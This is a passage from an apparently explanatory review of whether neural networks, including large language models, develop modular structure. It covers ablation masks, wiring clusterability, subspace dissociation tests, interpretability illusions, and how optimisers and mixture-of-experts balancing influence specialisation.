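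Gradient descent can find more orderly solutions under the right conditions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it does so on Picbreeder images for a narrow range of network depths and connection densities. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's activity, and penalised the other network when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained with this penalty on the butterfly became visibly more regular inside.

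The same penalty helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. With the penalty and weight decay together, the model needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve unseen problems as with weight decay alone. So an open-ended search may not be necessary, although ordinary training may still need an addition such as this penalty.

### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem, because they learn basic and advanced subjects at the same time. A model needs some arithmetic to predict text about calculus before it has learned a general method for arithmetic. It may therefore learn shortcuts that work only in calculus.

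Their behavioural evidence comes from older models. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed when the list contained words.

Such failures are weak evidence of fracture. A model could have a single mechanism for addition and still fail because it misreads the list of animals. Correct answers don't settle the question either, since the trained skull network drew its picture perfectly. Kumar and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may have unified its methods of counting, or may have learned enough separate cases.

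### Finding the weights behind each operation

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had already developed a more direct test. Their method finds the weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task:

1. Freeze the trained weights and give each one a score that sets its probability of staying in the network, initially 90%.
2. Keep or delete each weight at random according to these probabilities, and run the network on one subtask.
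3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to minimise the error on the subtask plus α × the sum of the scores. Switching a weight on or off has no slope, so the program uses the slope of a smooth approximation.
4. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above one half. These form the mask for the subtask.

A larger α removes more weights. The researchers set α just below the level at which a mask for the whole task began to hurt accuracy. To check whether two subtasks use different weights, they deleted all the weights in one subtask's mask and tested the network on both subtasks.

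In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d, keeping the last two digits of each sum. A single adder could handle both sums if the network used it twice. A feedforward network can't do that in one pass, so it received one pair at a time. A recurrent network received both pairs for several steps and could add them in turn. Guessing would give 1% accuracy:

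| Weights deleted | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | Recurrent: a + b | Recurrent: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Mask for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation, so the networks had two modules that did the same job. They were fractured without being very entangled.

But the two sums had separate inputs and outputs, so deleting a mask also cut those connections. When Csordás and colleagues kept the input and output weights needed for the whole task and deleted only the hidden weights for a + b, the feedforward network got 7% on a + b and 62% on c + d. When they kept every weight in the input and output layers, it got around 90% on both. The hidden layers apparently contained spare subnetworks that could also add, which the researchers could not fully explain.

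The method can detect sharing. After the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, the method showed that the two sums shared almost all their hidden weights.

In another experiment, a feedforward and a recurrent network each used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, with an extra signal to choose between them, and the operations were entangled. Deleting the multiplication weights cut the feedforward network's accuracy on addition to 20%, and deleting the addition weights cut its accuracy on multiplication to 69%. Deleting either set of weights made the recurrent network fail at both operations. Whether operations shared weights therefore depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were alike.

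### Why a network might learn the same thing twice

Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send each answer to the right output. Ordinary weights change a signal as they carry it, so learning a second adder may be easier than reusing the first.

They found a similar lack of reuse in networks that had learned to translate every type of command, such as "jump twice", into actions. They trained masks for these networks on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other actions appeared in combinations. With these masks, accuracy fell sharply on combinations that included "jump", even though the same rules applied. The networks must have used extra weights for those combinations.

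Image classifiers, however, had parts that specialised in different categories. Removing the weights that only one category needed lowered accuracy on that category by 40% to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in a network with 110 layers. Accuracy on other categories fell little. A network can therefore specialise considerably even if it fails to reuse an operation.

### Tests in large models

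In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) applied a similar method to neurons and attention heads in four language models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They asked the models about the same facts in different formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of units that the model needed for that combination but not for others.

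In one 7-billion-parameter model, removing the set for a country's official language lowered accuracy in the chosen format by 29% to 89%, and accuracy on other formats and other facts by at most 8%. This suggests that the model has several partly separate ways to retrieve a fact. But the search rewarded sets with this selective effect, so it could have found them even if the formats also shared a large mechanism.

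Tests of step-by-step reasoning gave further evidence of separate routes. In a 9-billion-parameter model, removing a format's own set lowered accuracy by between 20% and 72% when the model answered directly, but by between 12% and 30% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made the model depend more on the sets for other formats.

Elhelo and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training. In 47.9% of cases where the model could already give a fact in one format and could handle a second format, it still couldn't give the fact in the second. Some of this gap is expected, because choosing an answer from a list requires less knowledge than producing it.

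Other studies differ on how much language models reuse components across tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants, each pair drawn from the same task, and found that circuits for one variant often failed on the other. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which models reused attention heads and much of the same circuit across different tasks.

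The level of detail may explain part of the disagreement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how often the same parts recurred across different inputs for one task. When a part had to recur in at least 85% of inputs, average reuse was 60.8% for large components and practically zero for neurons. The choice of method also matters, since circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Some apparent fracture may therefore come from the measurements.

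### Can ordinary training favour separation?

The picture networks are a poor model of language models in one important respect. Each was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so discovering symmetry would have helped it little. A language model is trained on the same regularities in many contexts and has to predict text it has never seen. Kumar and colleagues suggested training one network on many skulls to see whether it unifies the two sides, but they had not done so.

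Ordinary training can favor a factored solution in small transformers. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent random processes into a single token at each step. The tokens' labels did not reveal the five parts. A model could track every combination of the processes' states, which takes 242 dimensions of activity, or track each process separately, which takes 10.

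After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity, and each process had its own subspace. This also happened in models with room for all 242 dimensions, and training included no weight decay. When the processes were not fully separable, the models still learned a factored version first, even though it was less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually.

The counting argument leaves out this kind of preference. But these subspaces can share units, so the result doesn't show that the wiring is modular. The data also came from processes that the researchers had built to be separable.

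Reuse may also depend on the model's design. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes a toy model with a limited attention window that learned reusable representations of function and language. A version with full attention predicted almost equally well but showed much weaker reuse of function at the positions tested, though it may have had reusable representations elsewhere.

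## Whether modular wiring and modular function go together

Researchers who disagree about whether networks are modular are often measuring different things. The separate subspaces in Shai and colleagues' transformers may share units, and two groups of units with few connections between them can still perform the same function.

### Two halves joined by a few links

Béna and Goodman built networks with modular wiring and tested whether modular function followed. Each network had two recurrent halves of 25 units. The units within each half were densely connected, and a chosen fraction p of the 625 possible connections ran from each half to the other. Each half received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, and the correct choice depended on whether the digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each half could do its share by recognising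 its own digit and sending the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

In this design, Q depends only on p:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the links between the halves disappear.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing:** They froze the trained network and trained a separate one to read each digit from the activity of one half. A specialised half reveals its own digit but not the other.
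- **Ablation:** They trained one readout to identify both digits from both halves, then silenced one half to see which digit the readout lost.
- **Correlation:** They kept one digit the same, changed the other, and measured how similar the activity of each half remained.

Each measure gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe on one half of the network identifies that half's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 55%, where guessing gives 10%. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1, these become 0.9 and 0.5, a difference of 0.4. If the other half favours its own digit by the same amount, the network's specialisation is 0.4.

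All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, a level often taken as a sign of real modules. At a Q of 0.4, there are still about 69 connections between the modules in each direction. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Q is already 0.49 when 1% of the possible links between modules are present, or about six in each direction, so the range that matters for function covers only the last few hundredths of the score.

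Accuracy increased with the number of links, so training could improve accuracy by using the extra ones. The loss did not reward either half for ignoring the other half's digit.

### The task, the resources and the moment of measurement

The amount of specialisation also depended on the task. The halves specialised little when the two images often showed the same digit, because knowing one digit helped to identify the other. They specialised more when each half received letters from its own separate set.

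Scarce resources encouraged specialisation, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. The number of links between the halves had the most influence when each half received only its own digit. When both halves received both digits, specialisation was weaker and the number of units had the most influence. The halves divided the work once each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. This agrees with Wu and Gu's finding that learning more tasks increased modularity only in small networks.

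Specialisation also depended on how the network gave its answer. In one version, each half had its own output, and the network used the answer from the more confident half. One half often produced all the answers, so it needed information about both digits, which lowered its specialisation score. Béna and Goodman point out that producing the answer and supplying context could count as separate functions, although their measures do not detect this division.

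Specialisation also changed while a network processed a single example, so the same network can look modular at one step and mixed a few steps later. With fixed images and many links, specialisation fell as soon as the halves began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images, it kept falling, because each step brought new information worth sharing. When the digits appeared at different times, a half whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other digit.

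Béna and Goodman used very small networks with two modules that they defined by hand, and they accept that they could have missed specialised groups that span both modules. Their result still shows that a high Q does not guarantee separate functions. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, starts from the same problem, that building modules into a network's architecture does not guarantee that they will specialise.

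### Do clusters in trained networks do distinct work?

In ordinary training, gradient descent determines the wiring. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues measured how clearly that wiring divides into groups, using a score called n-cut that is lower when the groups are clearer. For each group of units, n-cut divides the total weight of the connections that leave the group by the total weight attached to the group's units, then adds up the results. For the two triangles joined by one link, it is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29.

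Filan and colleagues divided the neurons in each of several small image classifiers into 12 groups. Before training, n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, which means that about 86% of the weight attached to an average group led outside it. Training lowered the score in nearly every condition. To check whether this reflected the arrangement of the weights or only their sizes, they compared each network with 50 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer.

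Dropout made the small classifiers more clusterable than their shuffled copies. L1 and L2 penalties also lowered n-cut before pruning, but they reduced the advantage over shuffled copies, which means that much of their effect came from the distribution of weights. Sparsity complicates the interpretation of Q in the same way.

Six larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Mid-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually had no such advantage unless training included both dropout and pruning. Even a clear advantage over shuffled copies can be small. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier report on this work, describes the trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

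The task had some influence on clusterability. Networks that had to add the categories of two side-by-side images were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, than networks whose two images always belonged to the same category, but their raw n-cut was no better.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, then tested whether such clusters have distinct functions. They compared each cluster within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. They removed the units in each cluster or random group and measured how much accuracy fell, both overall and for each category. They also generated an image to activate all the units in it as strongly as possible, since units that one image can strongly activate together probably respond to related features.

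An unusually large number of clusters were important for accuracy, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random group, and in ResNet-18 it was slightly less important. Clusters tended to respond to related features, but removing them did not harm particular categories more selectively than removing random groups did.

Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between clusters based on weights and clusters based on correlated activity. Only the weight-based clusters can show whether wiring predicts function, because units with correlated activity are likely to respond to the same image anyway. In VGG-16, an ImageNet network, generated images activated the average weight-based cluster roughly 9% to 15% more strongly than random groups, so the wiring predicts function, but only weakly.

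Later researchers, including Soligo and colleagues, mostly tried to create modules instead of searching for them in finished networks. Rossigneux and Haroun made groups of units compete, but modularised only a few layers. They caution that this does not show that a whole network computes in modules, which would require chains of modules across its depth.

### Separate functions with little separation in the wiring

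Function can also be more modular than wiring. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks with two preset groups of units. Training penalised mutual information, which measures how much the activity of one group reveals about the other. On a task that required separating mixed signals, groups based on correlated activity matched the preset ones with a score of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the penalty, the score was 0.02.

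The Q of the connections was only 0.088, compared with about zero without the penalty. According to the published version, functional specialisation appeared before structural specialisation during training. On a second task, which required remembering two independent things, units still had mixed selectivity unless training included the penalty.

### Separate units, rotations and general linear maps

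These experiments all look for modules among groups of units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla distinguish three levels at which two functions can be separate. At the strictest level, the two functions use different units. At the next, they separate after a rotation of the network's activity. At the loosest, they separate only after a general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the activity.

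Suppose two units carry two signals, a and b:

| | Activity of the two units | When a = 3 and b = 1 | After removing only a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | (a, b) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Rotated | (0.71(a − b), 0.71(a + b)) | (1.4, 2.8) | (−0.7, 0.7) |
| Skewed | (2a + b, a + 2b) | (7, 5) | (1, 2) |

With separate units, setting the first unit to zero removes a and leaves b alone. Doing the same in the rotated network damages both signals. To remove only a, an experimenter has to rotate the activity by 45 degrees, set a to zero and rotate back.

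In the skewed network, the signal a changes the units in the direction (2, 1) and the signal b changes them in the direction (1, 2), only 37 degrees away. A rotation preserves this angle, so it cannot place the two signals on perpendicular axes. A general linear map can change the angle and recover each signal separately, using a = (2 × first unit − second unit)/3 and b = (2 × second unit − first unit)/3.

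In a real network, each function can have a subspace of many dimensions, and a third subspace holds everything else. For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained the map so that a simple readout could perform each task from its own subspace. They then set one subspace to zero at every time step and tested both tasks on new trials. Their dissociation score is

score = smaller loss on the targeted tasks − larger loss on the other tasks

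with negative values counted as zero. If removing A's subspace costs 50 points on A and 5 on B, and removing B's costs 40 points on B and 10 on A, the score is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

They applied this to networks like those Yang and colleagues had studied, trained on 11 tasks. They compared two of the tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. A unit's activity cannot fall below zero in the softplus networks and stays between −1 and 1 in the tanh networks.

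| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

When a program searched for a better assignment of the tanh network's units, the score rose only to 0.08. The network therefore had separable functions, but not in separate units, as Driscoll and colleagues had suspected. The softplus network scored slightly lower with a general linear map than with a rotation. Since every rotation is a linear map, the search for a map does not always find the best one.

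Tasks that share most of their computation did not separate. For the two tasks of choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay, the best score at any setting of the general map was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks.

In another experiment, ten tanh networks received moving coloured dots as input, and a signal set whether the task was to judge motion or colour. This experiment needed the most flexible level, a general linear map, which scored about 0.26, while separate units and rotations scored near zero. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about chance, but left accuracy on colour at 84%. Removing the colour subspace had the opposite effect.

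### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also trained maps for image models to separate content (the objects and their layout) from style (texture, colours and artistic rendering). Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. If the style subspace works, an image's nearest neighbours there should share its style more often than its nearest neighbours in the content subspace do. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the ratio of these two rates was 1.1 for separate units, 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a general linear map. For content, the ratios were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other designs showed a similar pattern, but in the ResNet family the ratios stayed close to 1 even with a general map.

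For language models, they separated grammar from meaning. The scores below are 0 if both subspaces are equally good at finding a matching sentence and 1 if only the intended one can find it:

| | Pythia-410M: grammar | Pythia-410M: meaning | GPT-2 XL: grammar | GPT-2 XL: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
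| After a general linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The result for meaning is less surprising, because paraphrases often share words. The sentences with matching grammar had few words in common.

These tests are weaker than the ones on recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues compared which images or sentences lay close together, but did not remove a subspace and test what the model could still do. That test matters because a network can carry information in a direction that it does not depend on. In their own motion and colour experiment, an older method found one direction that predicted the motion well and another that predicted the colour well, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

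### What a flexible map can find in any network

A successful separation reveals less about the network when the map is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, such maps worked almost perfectly even on networks with random weights, and they still worked on new test data.

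Linear maps are much more limited, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a dispute over whether they are too permissive or too restrictive. Some small recurrent networks represent sequences in a way that no linear map can separate. According to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known to use such a representation for a variable that affects its output.

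Many studies swap activity between inputs instead of deleting it. In the usual procedure, described in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), a program learns a linear map, copies the chosen part of the activity from one input to another, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this procedure can appear to find a variable that the network does not use, even when the copied part is a single direction.

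Suppose unit 1 differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 could change the output but is zero on both prompts. The activity is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Copying the value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from A to B changes B's activity to (0, 1), which activates unit 2 and changes the output. Ablating the diagonal direction also activates unit 2, changing A's activity from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5).

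Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in a real language model. A direction in one feedforward layer seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction that did encode the position, which they confirmed by tracing how other parts of the model wrote to it and read from it.

Several controls make a claim about subspaces more convincing:

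- **New examples.** *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes learned subspaces that were supposed to hold the carry digit in addition. They took up about half of the model's 4,096 dimensions but still failed to work reliably on new problems.
- **Shuffled targets.** When Saha and colleagues shuffled the correct answers for motion and colour before training the map, the dissociation score fell from 0.26 to 0.01.
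- **Random subspaces.** Maps that stretched activity by the same amounts but in random directions scored 0.001. A random subspace usually carries little of the network's activity, however, so removing it may do little harm for that reason alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own control, which matched the size of the subspace but not how much the model used it.
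- **Functions that should not separate.** Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's content from the digit it showed. This failed, as it should, because the content determines the digit.
- **Normal activity.** An experimenter can check whether the altered activity resembles anything the network produces by itself. In the two-unit example, activating unit 2 would reveal the problem.

Saha and colleagues' controls make it unlikely that their map created the dissociation between motion and colour from nothing, but do not rule out that a dormant pathway contributes to the effect.

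### What each level offers someone checking a network

Someone who wants to verify a network part by part gains most from separate units, especially if the wiring also separates them. They can delete one part, list every connection into it and test it alone, just as each dial on Simon's safe can be tested alone.

If two functions are separate only after a rotation, an inspector can still monitor or remove one of them, but has to know the rotation. The separation may also last for only one step, because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit. For example, a ReLU unit that receives 0.71(a − b) passes something on only when a is greater than b, which depends on both signals. The inspector also has to check that the functions stay separate in later layers.

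A general linear map offers the same kind of access but can magnify small errors when it separates directions that are almost parallel. Some of the maps for image models stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, though the separation did not depend on such extreme cases.

In the motion and colour networks, both tasks also depend on activity outside the two subspaces. Removing all of that activity lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so examining only the two subspaces would miss this dependence.

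### Measurements for comparing the rival views

Researchers could compare the competing explanations by taking the following measurements on the same networks, before, during and after training:

- Q and n-cut, compared with copies that have the same weights in a shuffled arrangement. If units have positions, the copies should also have equally short connections.
- The effect on every task of removing each cluster found from the wiring, compared with removing random groups of the same size and similar activity.
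- The dissociation score for separate units, rotations and general linear maps, with all the controls above and with the same amount of activity removed at each level.
- The strength of the connections between the resulting subspaces, after rewriting the weights in the coordinates of the map. For nonlinear networks, this would require the slopes around typical activity. It would show whether the functions influence each other, even when no unit belongs to only one of them.
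- Each of these scores at several time steps or layers, since a separation at one point may disappear at the next.

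## Whether standard frontier training favours modules

Most of the experiments so far added something to training, such as a penalty or a spatial rule. Developers of frontier language models instead follow a fairly standard recipe, so the question is whether any part of that recipe already acts as one of the proposed causes of modularity.

The public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers release the trained weights and often a technical report. DeepSeek (2026) describes one of the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The company estimated that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind the best closed models of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable details of their strongest models, such as the optimiser, the proportions and order of the training data, or how they balance any experts. Their training methods could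 favour modules in ways that those of the open models do not.

### The loss and weight decay

The main loss measures how well a model predicts each token from the ones before it:

loss = − sum over tokens of log(probability given to the correct token)

Nothing in this formula depends on how many connections the model has, how long they are or how many units are active.

Weight decay acts on the weights, but it does not favour separate channels over rotated ones. Qian and colleagues therefore suspect that weight decay will not effectively produce modules in any network. The argument is weaker for nonlinear layers. If a network mixes two signals before a ReLU, the penalty may stay the same, but the layer computes something different, and later layers may be unable to undo the mixing. The activation function could therefore favour some separation by itself.

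### Adam, Muon and single units

The optimiser is the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope. Adam, long the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight separately:

change in weight = − learning rate × (average recent slope) / √(average recent squared slope)

On the first step, Adam moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Where the weights end up therefore depends on which coordinates describe the network. Suppose the loss falls four times as fast with the first weight as with the second. The table gives the first step, in units of the learning rate, in the ordinary coordinates and in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees (with the result rotated back):

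| | Ordinary coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0) |

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats all the weights in a matrix together. It splits the matrix of average slopes, M, into directions (U and V) and their strengths (S), then sets every strength to 1:

M = U S Vᵀ

change in weights = − learning rate × U Vᵀ

Rotating the coordinates rotates this change in the same way, so Muon gives individual units no special role.

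The difference could matter most in the residual stream. Most of a transformer's operations would work equally well if the stream and all the weights that read from or write to it were rotated together, so there is little reason for information to line up with the stream's individual entries. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual entries have special significance, and tentatively attributed this to Adam's separate rescaling. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent and concludes that Adam is the cause. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse after some random rotations of the weights, though other rotations do no harm or even help.

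In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) showed the same dependence inside attention heads. Singh started with two transformers that computed exactly the same function but whose attention weights differed by a rotation. When trained with Adam, they diverged on the first step, and by the end of training the combined weights that control attention differed by 56%. When trained with gradient descent, the two models stayed equivalent except for rounding errors.

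These results show that Adam depends on the coordinates, but not that it makes single units meaningful. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether single units are meaningful in 12 language models. The researchers matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another, then checked how well the pairs' responses correlated on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 and fell to 0.25 after a random rotation, a small drop that occurred in every pair of models. Rotation also weakened the match with human brain activity and with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness. A rotation chosen to improve the match between models did much better than the original units. Overall, single units carry only slightly more meaning than random directions.

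If Adam causes this alignment, it should weaken as developers move to Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that most open models are still trained with Adam, but that the Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 families were trained with Muon, and DeepSeek-V4 also uses it. Developers often keep Adam for some weights, such as the token embeddings, so the effect might not disappear completely. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that the two optimisers produce features of different quality. This doesn't show whether the alignment differs, because robust features can be spread over many units or confined to a few. De Varda and colleagues did not compare optimisers.

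Units with clear meanings may still not form modules, because different tasks could all depend on the same units. The choice of optimiser probably has more effect on whether researchers can find modules by looking at single units than on whether the model has separate functions.

### Shuffled data compared with changing goals

Each update of a language model's weights usually combines text from many subjects in fixed proportions, even though the training text changes subject constantly, which might seem to resemble Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the text for one update, called a global batch, is made up of many micro-batches. A micro-batch is the few sequences that one group of chips processes at a time, and it tends to come from a single subject. In the paper's experiments, a global batch had 512 or 1,024 sequences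 of 4,096 tokens each.

Each update to a language model averages over code, novels and law, so the goal hardly changes from one update to the next. Kashtan and Alon's circuits, by contrast, had time to adapt to each goal. Language model training is closer to the version of the linear model in which both goals applied at once, and that version also favoured the modular matrix. A language model's input also indicates which task it faces, whereas the logic circuits' input did not.

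Varied data can thus favour modules without any change of goals, provided the subjects combine the same separable skills. Subjects do share some skills, since a physics problem and a detective story both need grammar. The strength of the pressure depends on the model's capacity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 20 for every parameter, so it cannot store each sentence separately and has to reuse its weights. Different skills can then interfere, but the model could keep them apart by using different directions in the same units.

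### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a model on narrower data and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The model could forget old skills during these later stages, and modules might help protect those skills. Developers can also protect them by replaying earlier data, but closed laboratories do not disclose how much they do this.

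DeepSeek avoids much of the conflict in another way, by training separate copies of the pretrained model for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each copy gets its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These specialists share no weights, so they cannot interfere with each other while they learn. DeepSeek then trains a single model to imitate all of them, but nothing in that step requires the model to keep their skills in separate units.

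Training after pretraining may also come too late to reorganise a model. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons by the size of their contributions at successive points in training. The median correlation between consecutive rankings was 0.84 to 0.94 during pretraining and above 0.99 afterwards. Smaller weight changes between the later checkpoints could explain part of this difference. The models were also fully open, and may have had much less reinforcement learning than frontier models.

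### Where the layers and experts sit

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers spread its layers and experts across many. Sending data between chips takes time, much as long connections delay signals in a brain. But the loss does not include this delay, so gradient descent does not push the model to reduce it. Developers reduce it instead by rearranging the computation.

The delay can affect training if developers write it into the model's rules. DeepSeek-V3 limited the number of machines that could handle each token, which favoured using experts on the same machine together and so acted as a crude length penalty. DeepSeek removed the limit in V4 and redesigned how it divides the work, so even this pressure no longer applies.

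### How a mixture of experts routes tokens

The expert is the ingredient that most resembles a module. In a mixture of experts, the experts in a layer are small networks with no direct connections to one another, and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, about 3% of its total. The wiring is modular by design, but Béna and Goodman showed with their networks that modular wiring does not guarantee separate functions.

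For each token, the router gives every expert a score r, usually turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the k most probable experts:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / sum over all experts j of exp(rⱼ)

output = sum over the k chosen experts of pᵢ × (output of expert i)

Many models add a shared expert that is always active. If a few experts do slightly better at first, the router may send them more tokens, so they learn more and attract even more tokens. The rest go to waste, and the chips that hold the popular experts slow down all the others. Developers therefore add a balancing loss:

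balancing loss = N × sum over experts of fᵢ × Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is its average probability. The loss is high when the same experts have both a large share and a high probability.

Much depends on which tokens count towards f. Suppose there are four experts, each token uses one, and the probabilities match the shares. One micro-batch contains only code and uses experts 1 and 2, while another contains only novels and uses experts 3 and 4.

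| Tokens counted | Shares of the four experts | Balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code micro-batch alone | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Novel micro-batch alone | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 2 |
| Both together | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 |

If the software balances each micro-batch separately, as most open-source training software did when Qiu and colleagues wrote, the loss is 2, and training pushes code tokens towards the experts that specialise in novels. If it balances the two micro-batches together, the loss is already 1, its value for perfectly even use, and the experts can stay specialised. Balancing over small batches therefore directly discourages modules for whole subjects.

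Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods in models with up to 43 billion parameters. With micro-batch balancing, the models used nearly the same experts for code, mathematics and literature. With global balancing, they used some experts much more for one subject than for others. In a model with 15 billion parameters, global balancing also reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.78 to 5.60 and raised the score on a test of school mathematics from 48% to 54%.

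Qiu and colleagues also tested whether global balancing helped only because it counted more tokens. They counted just a random sample of the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch, and the benefit remained almost unchanged, so it came from the variety of the tokens rather than their number.

DeepSeek-V4 balances its experts mainly without a loss term, but adds a slight penalty for very uneven use within a single sequence. This penalty weakly discourages giving a document its own experts. In the first few layers that have experts, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts based only on which token it is, so experts there can specialise in a subject only through the words that are common in it.

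### What standard experts specialise in

Researchers disagree about what experts learn in standard models. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some find that experts learn broad subjects such as coding or biology, while others find that they learn mostly surface features of language. The paper's own analysis supports a view between these two, in which experts perform narrow operations that often matter only in one subject. Experts in early layers deal with parts of words, those in middle layers with syntax, those in deeper layers with knowledge of a subject, and those in late layers with formatting.

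*RouterInterp* (2026) argues that each expert handles a scattered set of very small topics, so no single label fits it. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) warns against expecting the router's choices to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for this.

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings by looking at neurons inside the experts. They studied six models and took the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to a type of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different types shared 15% to 24%. The specialised neurons were spread over experts that also handled other types of text. But experts with an unusually large share of the neurons for one type also tended to receive more of its tokens. An expert can therefore receive more text of one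 type without being dedicated to it.

Task format mattered too. The neurons for multiple-choice questions and for free text on the same kind of content overlapped by only 35%, while those for two samples in the same format overlapped by more than 60%. This fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that models use partly different units to state the same fact in different formats.

Routing accounts for some of the pattern, because a neuron contributes only when the router picks its expert. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert was used, the link between specialised neurons and routing weakened but did not disappear. One of the six models, GLM-4.7-Flash, belongs to a family trained with Muon, which suggests that specialised neurons do not depend on Adam. Whatever the optimiser, the activation function acts on each of these neurons separately, which it does not do for the entries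 of the residual stream.
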